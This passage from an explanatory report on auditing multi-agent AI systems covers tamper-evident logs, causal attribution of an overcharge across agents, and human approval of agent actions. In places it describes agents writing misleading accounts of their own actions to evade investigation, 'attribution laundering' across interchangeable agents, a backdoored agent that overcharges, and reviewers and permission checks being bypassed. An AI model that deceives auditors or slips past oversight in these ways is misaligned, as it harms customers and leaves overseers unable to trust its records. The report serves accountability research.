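If someone edits record 2 but leaves the stored hashes unchanged, an auditor who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at that record. Sharif's format uses a variant in which each entry stores the hash of the entire previous entry, so no hash protects the newest entry until the next one arrives. The format therefore recommends closing each session with an entry that contains a hash of all the earlier ones, and monitoring software should flag sessions that lack this entry.

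A hash chain alone cannot reveal events that the software never recorded. If B doesn't log A's request, the chain goes straight from opening the task to reserving the flight, and every hash still matches.

It also doesn't protect against tampering by whoever keeps the log. After deleting the limit, the travel company can recalculate the second, third and fourth hashes in far less than a second and store the new values. The result, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is a valid chain, so an outsider who has never seen the original can't detect the change.

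### What signatures and outside witnesses add

Signing the records prevents someone who can edit the stored log but doesn't have the private key from producing a convincing replacement. This protects B's log against an intruder or a dishonest storage company, and makes it hard for the travel company to disown a record it has already handed over. But the travel company can still rewrite the log and sign it with its own key.

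Nian and colleagues grade log integrity from 0 to 3. Level 0 means no protection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries; at level 2, a hash chain links them; and at level 3, they are also signed. A log can therefore receive the highest grade even if its keeper could rewrite it and sign it again.

Once an agent has an identity verified by an outside authority, Sharif recommends that a separate component write the agent's records and sign them with its own key. This component might be a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. B could then no longer omit or change entries about itself, although the travel company would normally run the gateway too.

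An outside witness can detect a rewritten log. Suppose the travel company sends its latest hash, e510, to an independent organisation at 14:15. If the company edits those records that evening, the hash at the same point in the chain becomes 96cf, which doesn't match the one the witness holds. The witness never has to see the records. The company can still rewrite records added since it last sent a hash, so if it sends one a day, it has up to a day to change a record undetected.

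Kuehlewind and Birkholz would use a *transparency log* for this, a register to which companies can only add entries. The log issues a receipt for each entry and gives all readers the same history, so a company can't show one version to Ana and another to the payment firm. They combine the log with *attestation*, evidence about the device and software that produced a record. Attestation helps an auditor decide whether the record came from a genuine recorder, and the receipt shows that the record existed when it was registered.

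To check one record in a long chain, the auditor needs all the records between it and the next hash that the witness holds, and most of them concern other customers. A *Merkle tree* lets the auditor check a record without seeing the others. The company hashes each record separately, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. It then publishes the root.

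To prove that Ana's record is in the tree, the company gives the auditor the record and one neighbouring hash from each level. The auditor combines them step by step and checks whether the result equals the published root, without seeing anyone else's booking. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below it, so a proof for n records needs about log₂ n hashes. A million records need 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

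### Records kept by the suspects

Even with signatures and witnesses, an auditor has to trust whoever wrote the record. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) object in *HANSARD* that current designs assume an honest recorder, whereas in a real investigation "the record is produced by the suspects". The travel company that may have to refund €180, for example, also keeps the log that could show why. An agent that expects an investigation might write misleading explanations of its own actions, so Sardianos and colleagues treat these explanations as something to investigate, not as testimony.

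One proposal puts witnesses, programs that are not agents themselves, at five points an agent must pass to act: calling a model, calling a tool, sending a message to another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. Each witness numbers the entries for each channel in sequence. If the entries for messages from B to C run 41, 42, 44, an auditor can tell that 43 is missing, which a hash chain over the surviving entries would not reveal.

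If the travel company also controls the witness, it could prevent a message from getting a number. Sardianos and colleagues concede that nobody can rule this out inside a single organisation. An auditor can only look for contradictions with other organisations' records. C's log should contain the request that B's log lacks, unless the payment firm also left it out. The two companies do business with each other, so Ana may find A's log more reassuring than matching logs from B and C.

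If a channel has no witness, its unrecorded messages leave no gap in the numbering. HANSARD therefore has the deployer publish a signed *readiness profile* before the system starts work, listing the channels it does and doesn't watch and how long it will keep the evidence. If records are missing later, a court can distinguish those that have disappeared from those the deployer never promised to keep.

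Sardianos and colleagues also limit what an investigator may conclude from each grade of evidence:

| Grade | Evidence | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A protected log with proofs that nobody altered it or left gaps, from one witness | A description of what the witness recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus tests of what would have happened otherwise | A claim about the cause |
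| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent witnesses in different organisations | A claim that names a person or company |

Under these rules, B's log could never justify blaming the travel company, however well the company protected it. That restriction makes sense when the log favors the company. But if the log showed that B had dropped the limit, most people would accept it as evidence against the company, and demanding a second witness over €180 seems excessive.

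HANSARD is an architecture, not a working system, and Sardianos and colleagues don't know whether companies could afford it at full scale. The existing protocols are not enough for auditing, because MCP has no audit function and A2A offers only an identifier for linking messages.

On a laptop, the operating system would be a natural place for a witness because it runs outside the agent and controls access to files and the network. Microsoft's principles include a tamper-evident log with a similar aim. Windows "should be able to verify" an agent's actions with it, but the page on these preview features doesn't document a finished log. Even if Microsoft builds one, the company that made agent A would also be supplying Ana's witness.

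### What the measurements show about current software

Nian and colleagues ran their own scanner, Agent Audit, on six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to find out how far agent software is from meeting their conditions. The scanner examined the code without running it and produced 617 security findings, 269 of which it rated critical. In 64% of all findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

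The scan looked for security problems and didn't measure whether the projects kept adequate logs. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The total also warrants some caution, because the scanner gave only 134 findings its highest confidence rating. A later version of the scanner, run separately on OpenClaw, classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those concerned the broad rights that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, so the share of false alarms may differ for the six projects.

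The evidence on speed is more direct. Aegis, another of the group's tools, pauses each tool call before it runs, checks its contents against a set of rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed entry to a hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

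Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test set, but this is weak evidence that it would stop attackers who know the rules and try to get around them. It also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls a day would trigger two or three false alarms, each of which might interrupt a task or need someone's attention.

No independent group has replicated these results, and Nian and colleagues have not audited one system from start to finish. Aegis records the agent that makes a call and the session it belongs to, but not the full chain back to the person who started the task. Its records could therefore show that B had requested €480, but not that the request traced back to Ana.

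Storage should not be a major obstacle. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per entry, so a million entries would fill at most 64 gigabytes. An entry like B's takes up less than one kilobyte. Getting three companies to record the same fields and pass on the same identifier is probably harder. When they don't, researchers can sometimes work out part of what happened from the agents' surviving output.

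### What complete logs reveal about people

A log that can settle Ana's dispute contains her travel dates, her spending and perhaps the reason for her trip. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how companies design logs but don't work out how to reconcile privacy with logging. Sharif proposes storing hashes instead of contents, but this protects short values poorly. If an entry contains the hash of a price in whole euros, anyone can hash every number from 1 to 1,000 and see which matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

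Deleting personal data also conflicts with a hash chain, because removing a record breaks the chain. In Sharif's format, a *tombstone* replaces the record. It keeps the original hash and includes the time and reason for the deletion, so that checking software can accept the break. The travel company could use the same procedure to remove A's request, along with the limit that proves its mistake. An auditor would see that a record had existed and the company's stated reason for deleting it, but not its contents.

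Trace identifiers carry the same tracking risk as agent identifiers. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a company receiving one can learn roughly how large a task is and which agents have already worked on it. They suggest replacing the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code when a task leaves an organisation. Only the organisation that created the code could translate it, so an investigator would need that organisation's cooperation.

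Companies can also collect data about agents that does not help with accountability. *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools* (Li, 2026) examines a Windows component that looks for the program names of AI coding agents, including Codex, Claude, Copilot and Cursor. When one runs, the component changes a marker in its report from "no" to "yes". The report has markers for four command-line agents, five desktop agents and twelve broader categories of programming tools. Li found no prompts or code in the report, and the component appears to discard how long each program ran.

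The feature was active on Li's own virtual machine, though Li hadn't turned it on. It was disabled in a test installation from Microsoft's public disk image. According to *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026), Li found the report in the queue for upload to Microsoft, marked as optional diagnostic data. Li concludes that Windows uploads it, though the published evidence doesn't include an actual transmission. In a fresh installation with US settings, the switch for optional data was already on, but users can turn it off.

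Microsoft has not explained what it uses these markers for. *Windows diagnostic data* says that information attached to most diagnostic events may help to recommend or promote products, including other companies' products, depending on the category of data. This doesn't establish that Microsoft uses the markers for advertising, but advertising is a very different purpose from settling a dispute like Ana's.

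The markers would be almost worthless as evidence. When Li ran a copy of the Windows command prompt renamed `codex.exe`, the component counted it as Codex. Even a correct marker would show Microsoft only that Ana had used an agent, which wouldn't help her find out who overcharged her.

A proper audit log would contain far more detail but could expose less of it. Ana's laptop could encrypt A's records and send only a Merkle root to an outside witness. If she later disputed a payment, she could disclose the records about that trip and use a few hashes to prove that they were in the original log. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes for years and the contents for a shorter time. Once the contents were deleted, Ana could prove her €300 limit only if someone had kept a copy of it.

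## How a harm is traced to particular agents

Suppose the companies behind A, B and C all hand over their logs of Ana's rebooking. An investigator still has to work out which agent's action led to the €480 charge. This is causal attribution, and it can fail in three ways:

- *The record is broken.* The logs may show that C charged the card but not which agents passed the task along, the kind of gap that Nian and colleagues warn about.
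- *The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to find.* A long task can produce hundreds of messages, and the one that did the damage may look harmless. "Charge €480 for this booking" is a perfectly normal thing for B to write.
- *No single step was decisive.* Several agents may have contributed, none of which could have prevented the harm alone. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that emerge between agents and that no single organisation's controls can reach.

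Better logging fills gaps in the record and makes a decisive step easier to find among many others. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a set of test cases that include what each agent received as well as what it wrote. The additional information improved attribution accuracy by up to 76%. But even with a perfect log, investigators can't identify a decisive step if there wasn't one.

### Changing one action at a time

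The usual test for a cause is *counterfactual*. The investigator changes one action and works out whether the harm would still have happened. If not, the action was a cause. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test.

Take the version of Ana's case in which A sent the €300 limit and B left it out of its request to C:

- *Agent A* did what Ana asked, so there is no mistake to correct. The investigator could delete A's request altogether, and then there would have been no charge. But that would make A a cause of anything that ever followed from a request.
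- *Agent B* could have included the limit. If C's software checks limits, C would have compared 480 with 300 and refused. B's omission was then a cause.
- *Agent C* could have asked for proof that Ana had agreed to €480. That would also have prevented the charge, so C's failure to ask was a cause too.

The result depends on what the investigator puts in place of the original action. Deleting A's request is a different change from correcting B's, so the investigator has to state which one the finding relies on. The result also depends on how the other agents would have reacted. If C would have ignored a limit anyway, B's failure to include one made no difference, although it was still a mistake.

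The test doesn't rank causes either. B and C both pass it, and nothing in the test makes B's omission worse than C's silence.

### Three checkers and two approvals

Suppose the payment firm places three checking agents in front of C, which charges a card only if at least two of them approve. All three approve the €480. If any one of them had refused, the other two approvals would still have been enough. By the but-for test, then, none of them caused the payment, even though it required approval from at least two of them.

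The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in 2004. Let k be the smallest number of other agents whose actions the investigator must change before the agent in question becomes decisive. Its *degree of responsibility* is then

1/(k + 1)

If the investigator changes the second checker's approval to a refusal, exactly two approvals remain and the payment still goes through. The first checker is now decisive, because its refusal would stop the payment. The investigator had to change one other agent's decision, so k = 1 and the first checker's degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The other two checkers also get 1/2 for the same reason. An agent that was decisive from the start, like B above, has k = 0 and a degree of 1. An agent that no such change could make decisive gets 0.

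The number corrects the but-for test's false result that nobody contributed, and shows how far each checker was from being able to stop the payment alone. But it isn't a share of the damage, because the three halves add up to 1.5. If each checker's operator paid half of Ana's €180, she would receive €270. The number is also the same for a checker that ignored the limit and one that never received it.

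Each checker's degree of responsibility also shrinks as the company adds checkers. If n checkers all approve a payment that needs t approvals, stopping it takes n − t + 1 refusals, so k, the number of other checkers who must also refuse, is n − t. With ten checkers and two required approvals, each checker's degree, 1/(k + 1), falls to 1/9. Sardianos and colleagues use the term *attribution laundering* for deliberately spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single agent makes a difference.

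### Finding the faulty step by reading the log

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The Who&When dataset, published in 2025, made it possible to measure how well this works. It contains 184 logs from failed runs of multi-agent systems, some designed by hand and others generated by an algorithm. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, and a language model tries to identify both. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve the section it is searching.

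It is easier to identify the agent responsible for a harm than the step that caused it. An agent may act many times in one run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best early judges named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

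Specialised methods have improved on this. *AgenTracer* trained a fairly small model on failures produced by planting errors or replaying runs with changes. On Who&When, it outperformed much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18%. *DeFA* (2026) links each step to the earlier steps it relied on and the later ones it affected. At best, it identified the exact step in 52.7% of cases, and it beat the strongest competing method by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points with each of three language models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also improved step accuracy on Who&When, but every method it compared still identified the agent much more often than the step.

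A larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, planted an error at one step and let the agents continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so they knew which step had caused each failure without relying on anyone's judgment.

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
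|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Best of the early judges | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, repeated by Du and Chen | Three ways of reading the log, with one open model | 41–51% | 26–34% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text runs | Simple step-by-step judge, with three models | 66–75% | 66–72% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text runs | *DeFA* | Higher with all three models | Higher with all three models |

The progress is real but probably smaller than the table suggests, because planted errors can be recognizable from their wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that scores each step separately by its words, so it can't check whether a step contradicts an earlier one. It still found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs in the two agent systems of *Who&When Pro* that record their reasoning. In one of these systems, the words that helped the classifier most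 included "already", "so" and "now".

That system, ALFAgent, which plays a text game, had another flaw. In 310 of 311 runs, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points, but they found the right step only 56% to 59% of the time even on the original runs.

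Nobody planted the error in Ana's case, so results on natural failures are more relevant to her. Xu and Gao also examined a dataset with both planted and natural errors. A word classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 54.5% of the natural errors, though there were only 55. An investigator who used either model to sort complaints would get a useful first guess, but it would be wrong nearly half the time.

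How well a method appears to identify the agents at fault also depends on how it is scored. On a third dataset, where several agents can be at fault, blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only an exactly correct list counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

People can also disagree about the labels. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that Who&When typically marks the first potential mistake, which a capable agent may later repair. If B had first misread Ana's limit as €500, corrected itself and then left the limit out, the misreading would be the first mistake but would have caused no harm. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) argues more broadly that such labels are judgments, and questions what they measure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent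 Systems* (2026) addresses this disagreement by keeping several experts' views of each failure, along with their reasons.

### Running the agents again

Even a judge that agreed with every expert would have only a log to read. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. In a collection of attacks on agents, they found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the test tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment, they could show no difference between the routes.

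They want investigators to run the counterfactual. In Ana's case, an investigator would restore B to its state just after A's message arrived, change one thing and let B continue. The investigator could run B several times with the limit in free text and several times with it in its own field. If B dropped the limit much more often in one version, that would be evidence that the format mattered. The investigator would also need to rerun B with nothing changed, to check that the restored B behaves like the original.

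A run restored from a saved state can easily differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them with a fixed program in place of a language model. With a tool failure rate of 5%, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases. With a rate of 20%, it differed in 20 cases. Copies of the same state always agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed that they differed from the original.

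The saved state had left out the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers restored that as well, all 24 runs matched the original. The final results had been identical even before this fix, so an investigator who compared only final results would have missed the differences.

Replaying a payment could charge Ana's card again. To prevent this, Sardianos and colleagues propose saving the random settings, the model version and every tool response while the agent works. During a replay, the agent receives the saved responses instead of contacting the real payment system. This works best when the company runs the model itself. If an outside provider can change the model without notice, the researchers would rather make no causal claim than publish a meaningless margin of error.

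In Ana's chain, three companies would have to save this information and make their agents available for testing. The travel company has little reason to do so voluntarily if it expects the test to show that B was at fault.

### When only the text survives

Investigators sometimes have nothing to replay, for example when someone copies a report by several agents into an email without the agents' names or logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents *implicit execution tracing*, a method for such cases that marks each agent's text as the agent writes it.

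A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one from many candidates with different probabilities. Implicit execution tracing shifts these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that depends on a secret key unique to each agent. Readers don't notice the pattern, but an auditor who holds all the keys can slide a window along the text and calculate which key best fits each part. A lasting change in the best-fitting key suggests that another agent took over. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, the shifts did not significantly change the agents' accuracy.

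Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations among four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a tree or a star around one central agent. It assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the agent that wrote them. ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which inferred authorship from style and content, stayed below 33%. The method had a smaller advantage over older watermarks with a separate key for each agent, which reached 74% to 84%.

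The researchers then removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs, used the marks to restore them, and asked a judge which agent was at fault. The judge was right in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the marks.

The token figure measures how well the method identifies who wrote each passage, while the lower figure measures how often a judge can then identify whose passage caused the failure. With all names intact, judges did this in only 33% to 54% of marked logs, so even perfect recovery of authorship would probably not raise the lower figure much above that range.

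Judging errors don't explain the whole gap. If the restored names had been right about 85% of the time and the two kinds of error were independent, the judges should have scored roughly 28% to 46%, but they scored lower. The token figure comes from a different set of conversations, and the marks may have been harder to read in the Who&When logs. Errors in short but important passages also reduce a judge's accuracy out of proportion to their length.

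The marks would do little to help Ana. B's request to C might consist of a card reference, an amount and a currency, so B would have almost no choice of words in which to hide a pattern. If B rewrites A's message, the new text carries B's mark, even if the idea came from A. The method also relies on every company marking its agents' text honestly and registering the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and Nian and colleagues don't claim that the marks withstand deliberate removal or forgery.

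### Audita and HANSARD

Two designs from 2026 try to turn causal attribution into findings that a sceptical outsider could check. Du and Chen built Audita mainly with teams of robots in mind, but it can also analyse a payment. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. An analysis then proceeds in stages:

1. Someone defines the harm, for example "the charge exceeded €300".
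2. Audita follows the citations back from the harm to find the messages that led to it.
3. It discards commands that never took effect. If B had sent two charge requests and C had rejected one, the rejected request would drop out here.
4. It calculates each remaining agent's degree of responsibility.
5. It runs the events again without the supposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

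The last stage makes a finding "certified". The certificate is exact if the agents can run again under identical conditions. With a commercial model that gives varying answers, it is a statistical estimate.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of agents solving school mathematics problems. Three agents each worked out an answer, another combined the answers, and others planned and checked the work. The researchers deliberately introduced faults. In 95% to 98% of the failures, an agent that worked out an answer shared responsibility with the agent that combined the answers, so a method that blames only one agent would nearly always have missed another. Audita's average distance from the correct degrees of responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge.

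The second test used more than a thousand simulated incidents in a robot facility, modelled on 42 public accident records. Audita identified the correct responsibilities in every main accident type. In 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, it assigned no blame, while language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". A chatbot given the three logs from Ana's dispute could therefore blame someone even if nobody was responsible.

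The correct answers in the tests come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, so a perfect score shows only that Audita applies the theory accurately. It does not show whether a court or a customer would consider the theory fair. All the evidence is also simulated. On the original Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly less often than ordinary judges did. If the three companies gave the investigator only their logs, Audita would be no more reliable than those judges at finding the responsible agent.

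Each additional suspected agent doubles the computing time, and Du and Chen put the limit at about eight suspects for an answer within a second. Disputes can be settled more slowly, and if the doubling continues, an hour would be enough for about 19 suspects.

HANSARD, whose grades of evidence decide what an investigator may conclude, deals more directly with attribution laundering. Sardianos and colleagues compare the effect of removing all agents with the effects of removing them one at a time. Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when the investigator removes the group of agents S, and let N be all the agents under investigation. The *synergy residual* is

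ρ = (v(N) − Σ v({a})) / v(N)

where the sum runs over every agent a in N. For the three checkers, removing any one changes nothing, so each v({a}) is 0. Removing all three stops the payment, so v(N) = 1 and ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. For A, B and C in a simple chain, removing any one stops the payment, and ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 tells the investigator that the combination produced the harm, which is a finding in itself. The payment firm could not then escape by pointing out that each checker was dispensable.

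A high value doesn't prove bad intent, because companies often install interchangeable agents to keep a service running when one fails, and these also produce a high value. Sardianos and colleagues haven't determined which values should raise suspicion or tested HANSARD in experiments.

The two designs also disagree about the degree of responsibility. Both use a later definition of causation by Halpern, under which an investigator may hold other agents' actions fixed but may not change them. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that 1/(k + 1) no longer applies, because there are no changed agents to count. Du and Chen instead count the agents in the smallest group that could have stopped the payment together, which is two of the three checkers, so they again get 1/2.

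HANSARD instead divides the effect with the *Shapley value*, which averages what each agent contributes over every order in which the agents could be removed. Each of the three checkers gets 1/3, so the shares add up to 1. Dividing Ana's €180 this way would give €60 per checker, but the shares divide a causal effect and don't establish that anyone owes the money.

After a negative result, Audita can formally clear an agent on the certified evidence, while HANSARD would report only that it found no cause within the limits of its search.

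### Causal contribution is not blame

One objection to all these calculations is that people can cause harm without doing anything wrong. A taxi driver who takes a burglar to a house contributes to the burglary. Du and Chen show that an attacker can exploit this. Suppose someone programs B to overcharge only when a customer's agent sends a spending limit. A's message then becomes a cause of the €480, even though it was exactly what Ana wanted. Every signature in the record is still valid. Du and Chen staged 600 incidents with similar attacks, and the innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 in all of them.

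Audita traces a harm to particular agents using four questions borrowed from negligence law. Did the agent have a duty, did it breach that duty, did the breach make a difference, and what harm resulted? An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and contributed to the harm. In the 600 staged incidents, Audita identified the attacker every time and never classified the innocent agent as culpable.

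This lets whoever writes the list of duties largely decide who is culpable. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If B must repeat a customer's limit in every payment request, B is culpable. If the list omits that duty but requires C to obtain proof of consent, C is culpable. The travel company and the payment firm would each prefer the list that places the blame on the other.

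An agent can also make a harmful mistake while fulfilling all its duties. Du and Chen prove that when such mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. Ana might therefore learn how the €480 charge happened and find that no agent broke a rule. Whether a company must still refund her is a question of liability.

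Sardianos and colleagues report cause, responsibility and accountability as separate findings and leave the verdict to people. They cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched human participants' judgments of responsibility. HANSARD traces an agent to a person or company by following the record of who was acting for whom, and by giving weight to who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened. In Ana's case, whether anyone could have intervened depends on whether they had a chance to see the €480 charge before C made it.

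## How people monitor agents and approve their actions

The easiest time to prevent the €480 charge was just before C made it, by showing Ana the price and waiting for her answer. Someone could also have watched the agents at work and stepped in, or read their records later and asked for the money back. All of this takes people's time, and agents can produce work much faster than people can review it.

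### Before, during and after an action

With *approval*, an agent waits for a person to agree before it acts. With *live supervision*, it carries on unless someone interrupts. With *review afterwards*, a person checks the record of a finished task for mistakes.

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action. If A enters Ana's flight on the wrong day of her calendar, she can move it, so it is enough for A to send her a list of its changes in the evening. Nobody can take back an email that the recipient has read, so A should ask her before sending one.

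| | Suits | Doesn't suit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders | Frequent routine steps |
| Live supervision | Long tasks that go wrong gradually | A card charge, which is over before anyone can react |
| Review afterwards | Reversible actions, and patterns across many tasks | Anything that nobody can undo |

Payments are harder to classify than the table suggests. Ana could get a refund, but only if she notices the charge in time and the travel company agrees. Leaving an action to later review is safer when Ana can reverse it herself than when she needs another party's consent.

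Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's model, Claude, made these judgements from individual calls, without seeing the rest of the customer's system. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where it is often easy to restore an earlier version. An assistant that books and pays for travel would probably take irreversible actions more often.

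### How many reviewers 200 agents need

Suppose the travel company runs 200 agents and each takes 30 actions an hour, which makes 6,000 actions. If the company sends 5% of them to a person for approval, reviewers receive 300 requests an hour. At one minute each, that is five hours of work every hour, so the company needs five full-time reviewers. In general,

reviewers = N × a × p × t / 60

where N is the number of agents, a is the number of actions per agent per hour, p is the share sent for approval, and t is the number of minutes per request. The company has most control over p:

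| Share sent for approval | Requests per hour | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 48 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 60 | 1 |
| 5% | 300 | 5 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 20 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 100 |

Five reviewers is a minimum, because requests arrive unevenly and queue up when they bunch together. If reviewers should be busy no more than 80% of the time, the company needs seven (5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25). Agents also work at night, and keeping even five reviewers on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes 21 employees on 40-hour contracts.

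The company could halve its review staff by allowing only 30 seconds per request. Overworked reviewers may well cut their review time to 30 seconds without telling anyone. Reid and colleagues' list of failures in multi-agent systems includes oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. This can easily happen because, under the formula, each request gets half the time if the company doubles its agents and keeps the same reviewers.

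### How people respond to approval requests

The best recent data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask for approval before most actions. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

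An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and once per session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. At one request a minute, the travel company's reviewers would reach 50 requests within an hour.

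Professional reviewers might do better, because the testers were trying to finish a programming task and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the study, because it wanted to replace most of the approval requests with *auto mode*, in which software checks each action and blocks the risky ones, so that Claude can work longer without interruption.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

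People also avoid reading approval requests by turning them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Claude Code users are exposed to many such requests. Another Anthropic study, of about 400,000 sessions, reports that they use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week.

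Experienced users still pay attention to what agents do. In the usage study from February 2026, Anthropic found that newer users let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

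That is plausible, but users mostly interrupt for reasons other than safety. They supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Someone who often corrects an agent's code may still miss a payment to the wrong account. Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but in 67% on complex ones.

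The agent can also stop by itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This would help Ana if A detected that €480 was a problem, but A would have no reason to ask if it had misread her limit as €500.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and the company scheduled the same change for most other Claude apps at the end of October. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

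### Making approvals worth reading

When people receive fewer approval requests, they have more time for the important ones. The travel company could sort actions by risk. Ordinary software can check whether anyone can undo the action, how much money is involved, whether the agent has dealt with this recipient before, and whether the amount exceeds the customer's limit. A charge of €480 against a limit of €300 would always need a person's approval, while the agent could change a seat without ever asking.

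Suppose 48 of the 300 hourly requests are irreversible. Reviewers could spend three minutes on each of these, let the agents go ahead with the other 252, and check one in ten of those afterwards for a minute each. That takes about 169 minutes per hour, so three reviewers could replace five and spend three times as long on each irreversible request. The saving depends on sorting the requests correctly, because a reviewer would probably never see a payment misclassified as reversible.

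It also matters which system decides when to ask a person for approval. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports that Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk". One reason is that the system an attacker would target is often the one that decides whether to ask. In A2A, B makes this decision by default, because it chooses whether to pause a task for authorisation. A gateway outside B could apply the €300 rule even if B missed it.

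*Planted errors* test whether reviewers are still reading. The company occasionally inserts requests that nobody should approve and counts how many the reviewers stop. Approving a planted request must have no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment, which changed only the displayed text. A reviewer who handles over 400 requests a day would hardly notice one more.

One planted request per working day gives about 20 results a month. If a reviewer stops 17 of them, the measured rate is 85%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. The company would do better to pool results across the team, and to plant errors late in a shift as well as early. It could then use the results to shorten shifts or cut the number of requests. If it only punished individual reviewers, they would have a reason to reject anything unusual.

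Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving, and a raw message between two agents may not tell them. A readable summary of the handoff from B to C could look like this:

```text
Request:           charge Ana's card €480
Customer's limit:  €300 in total
Limit sent to C:   no
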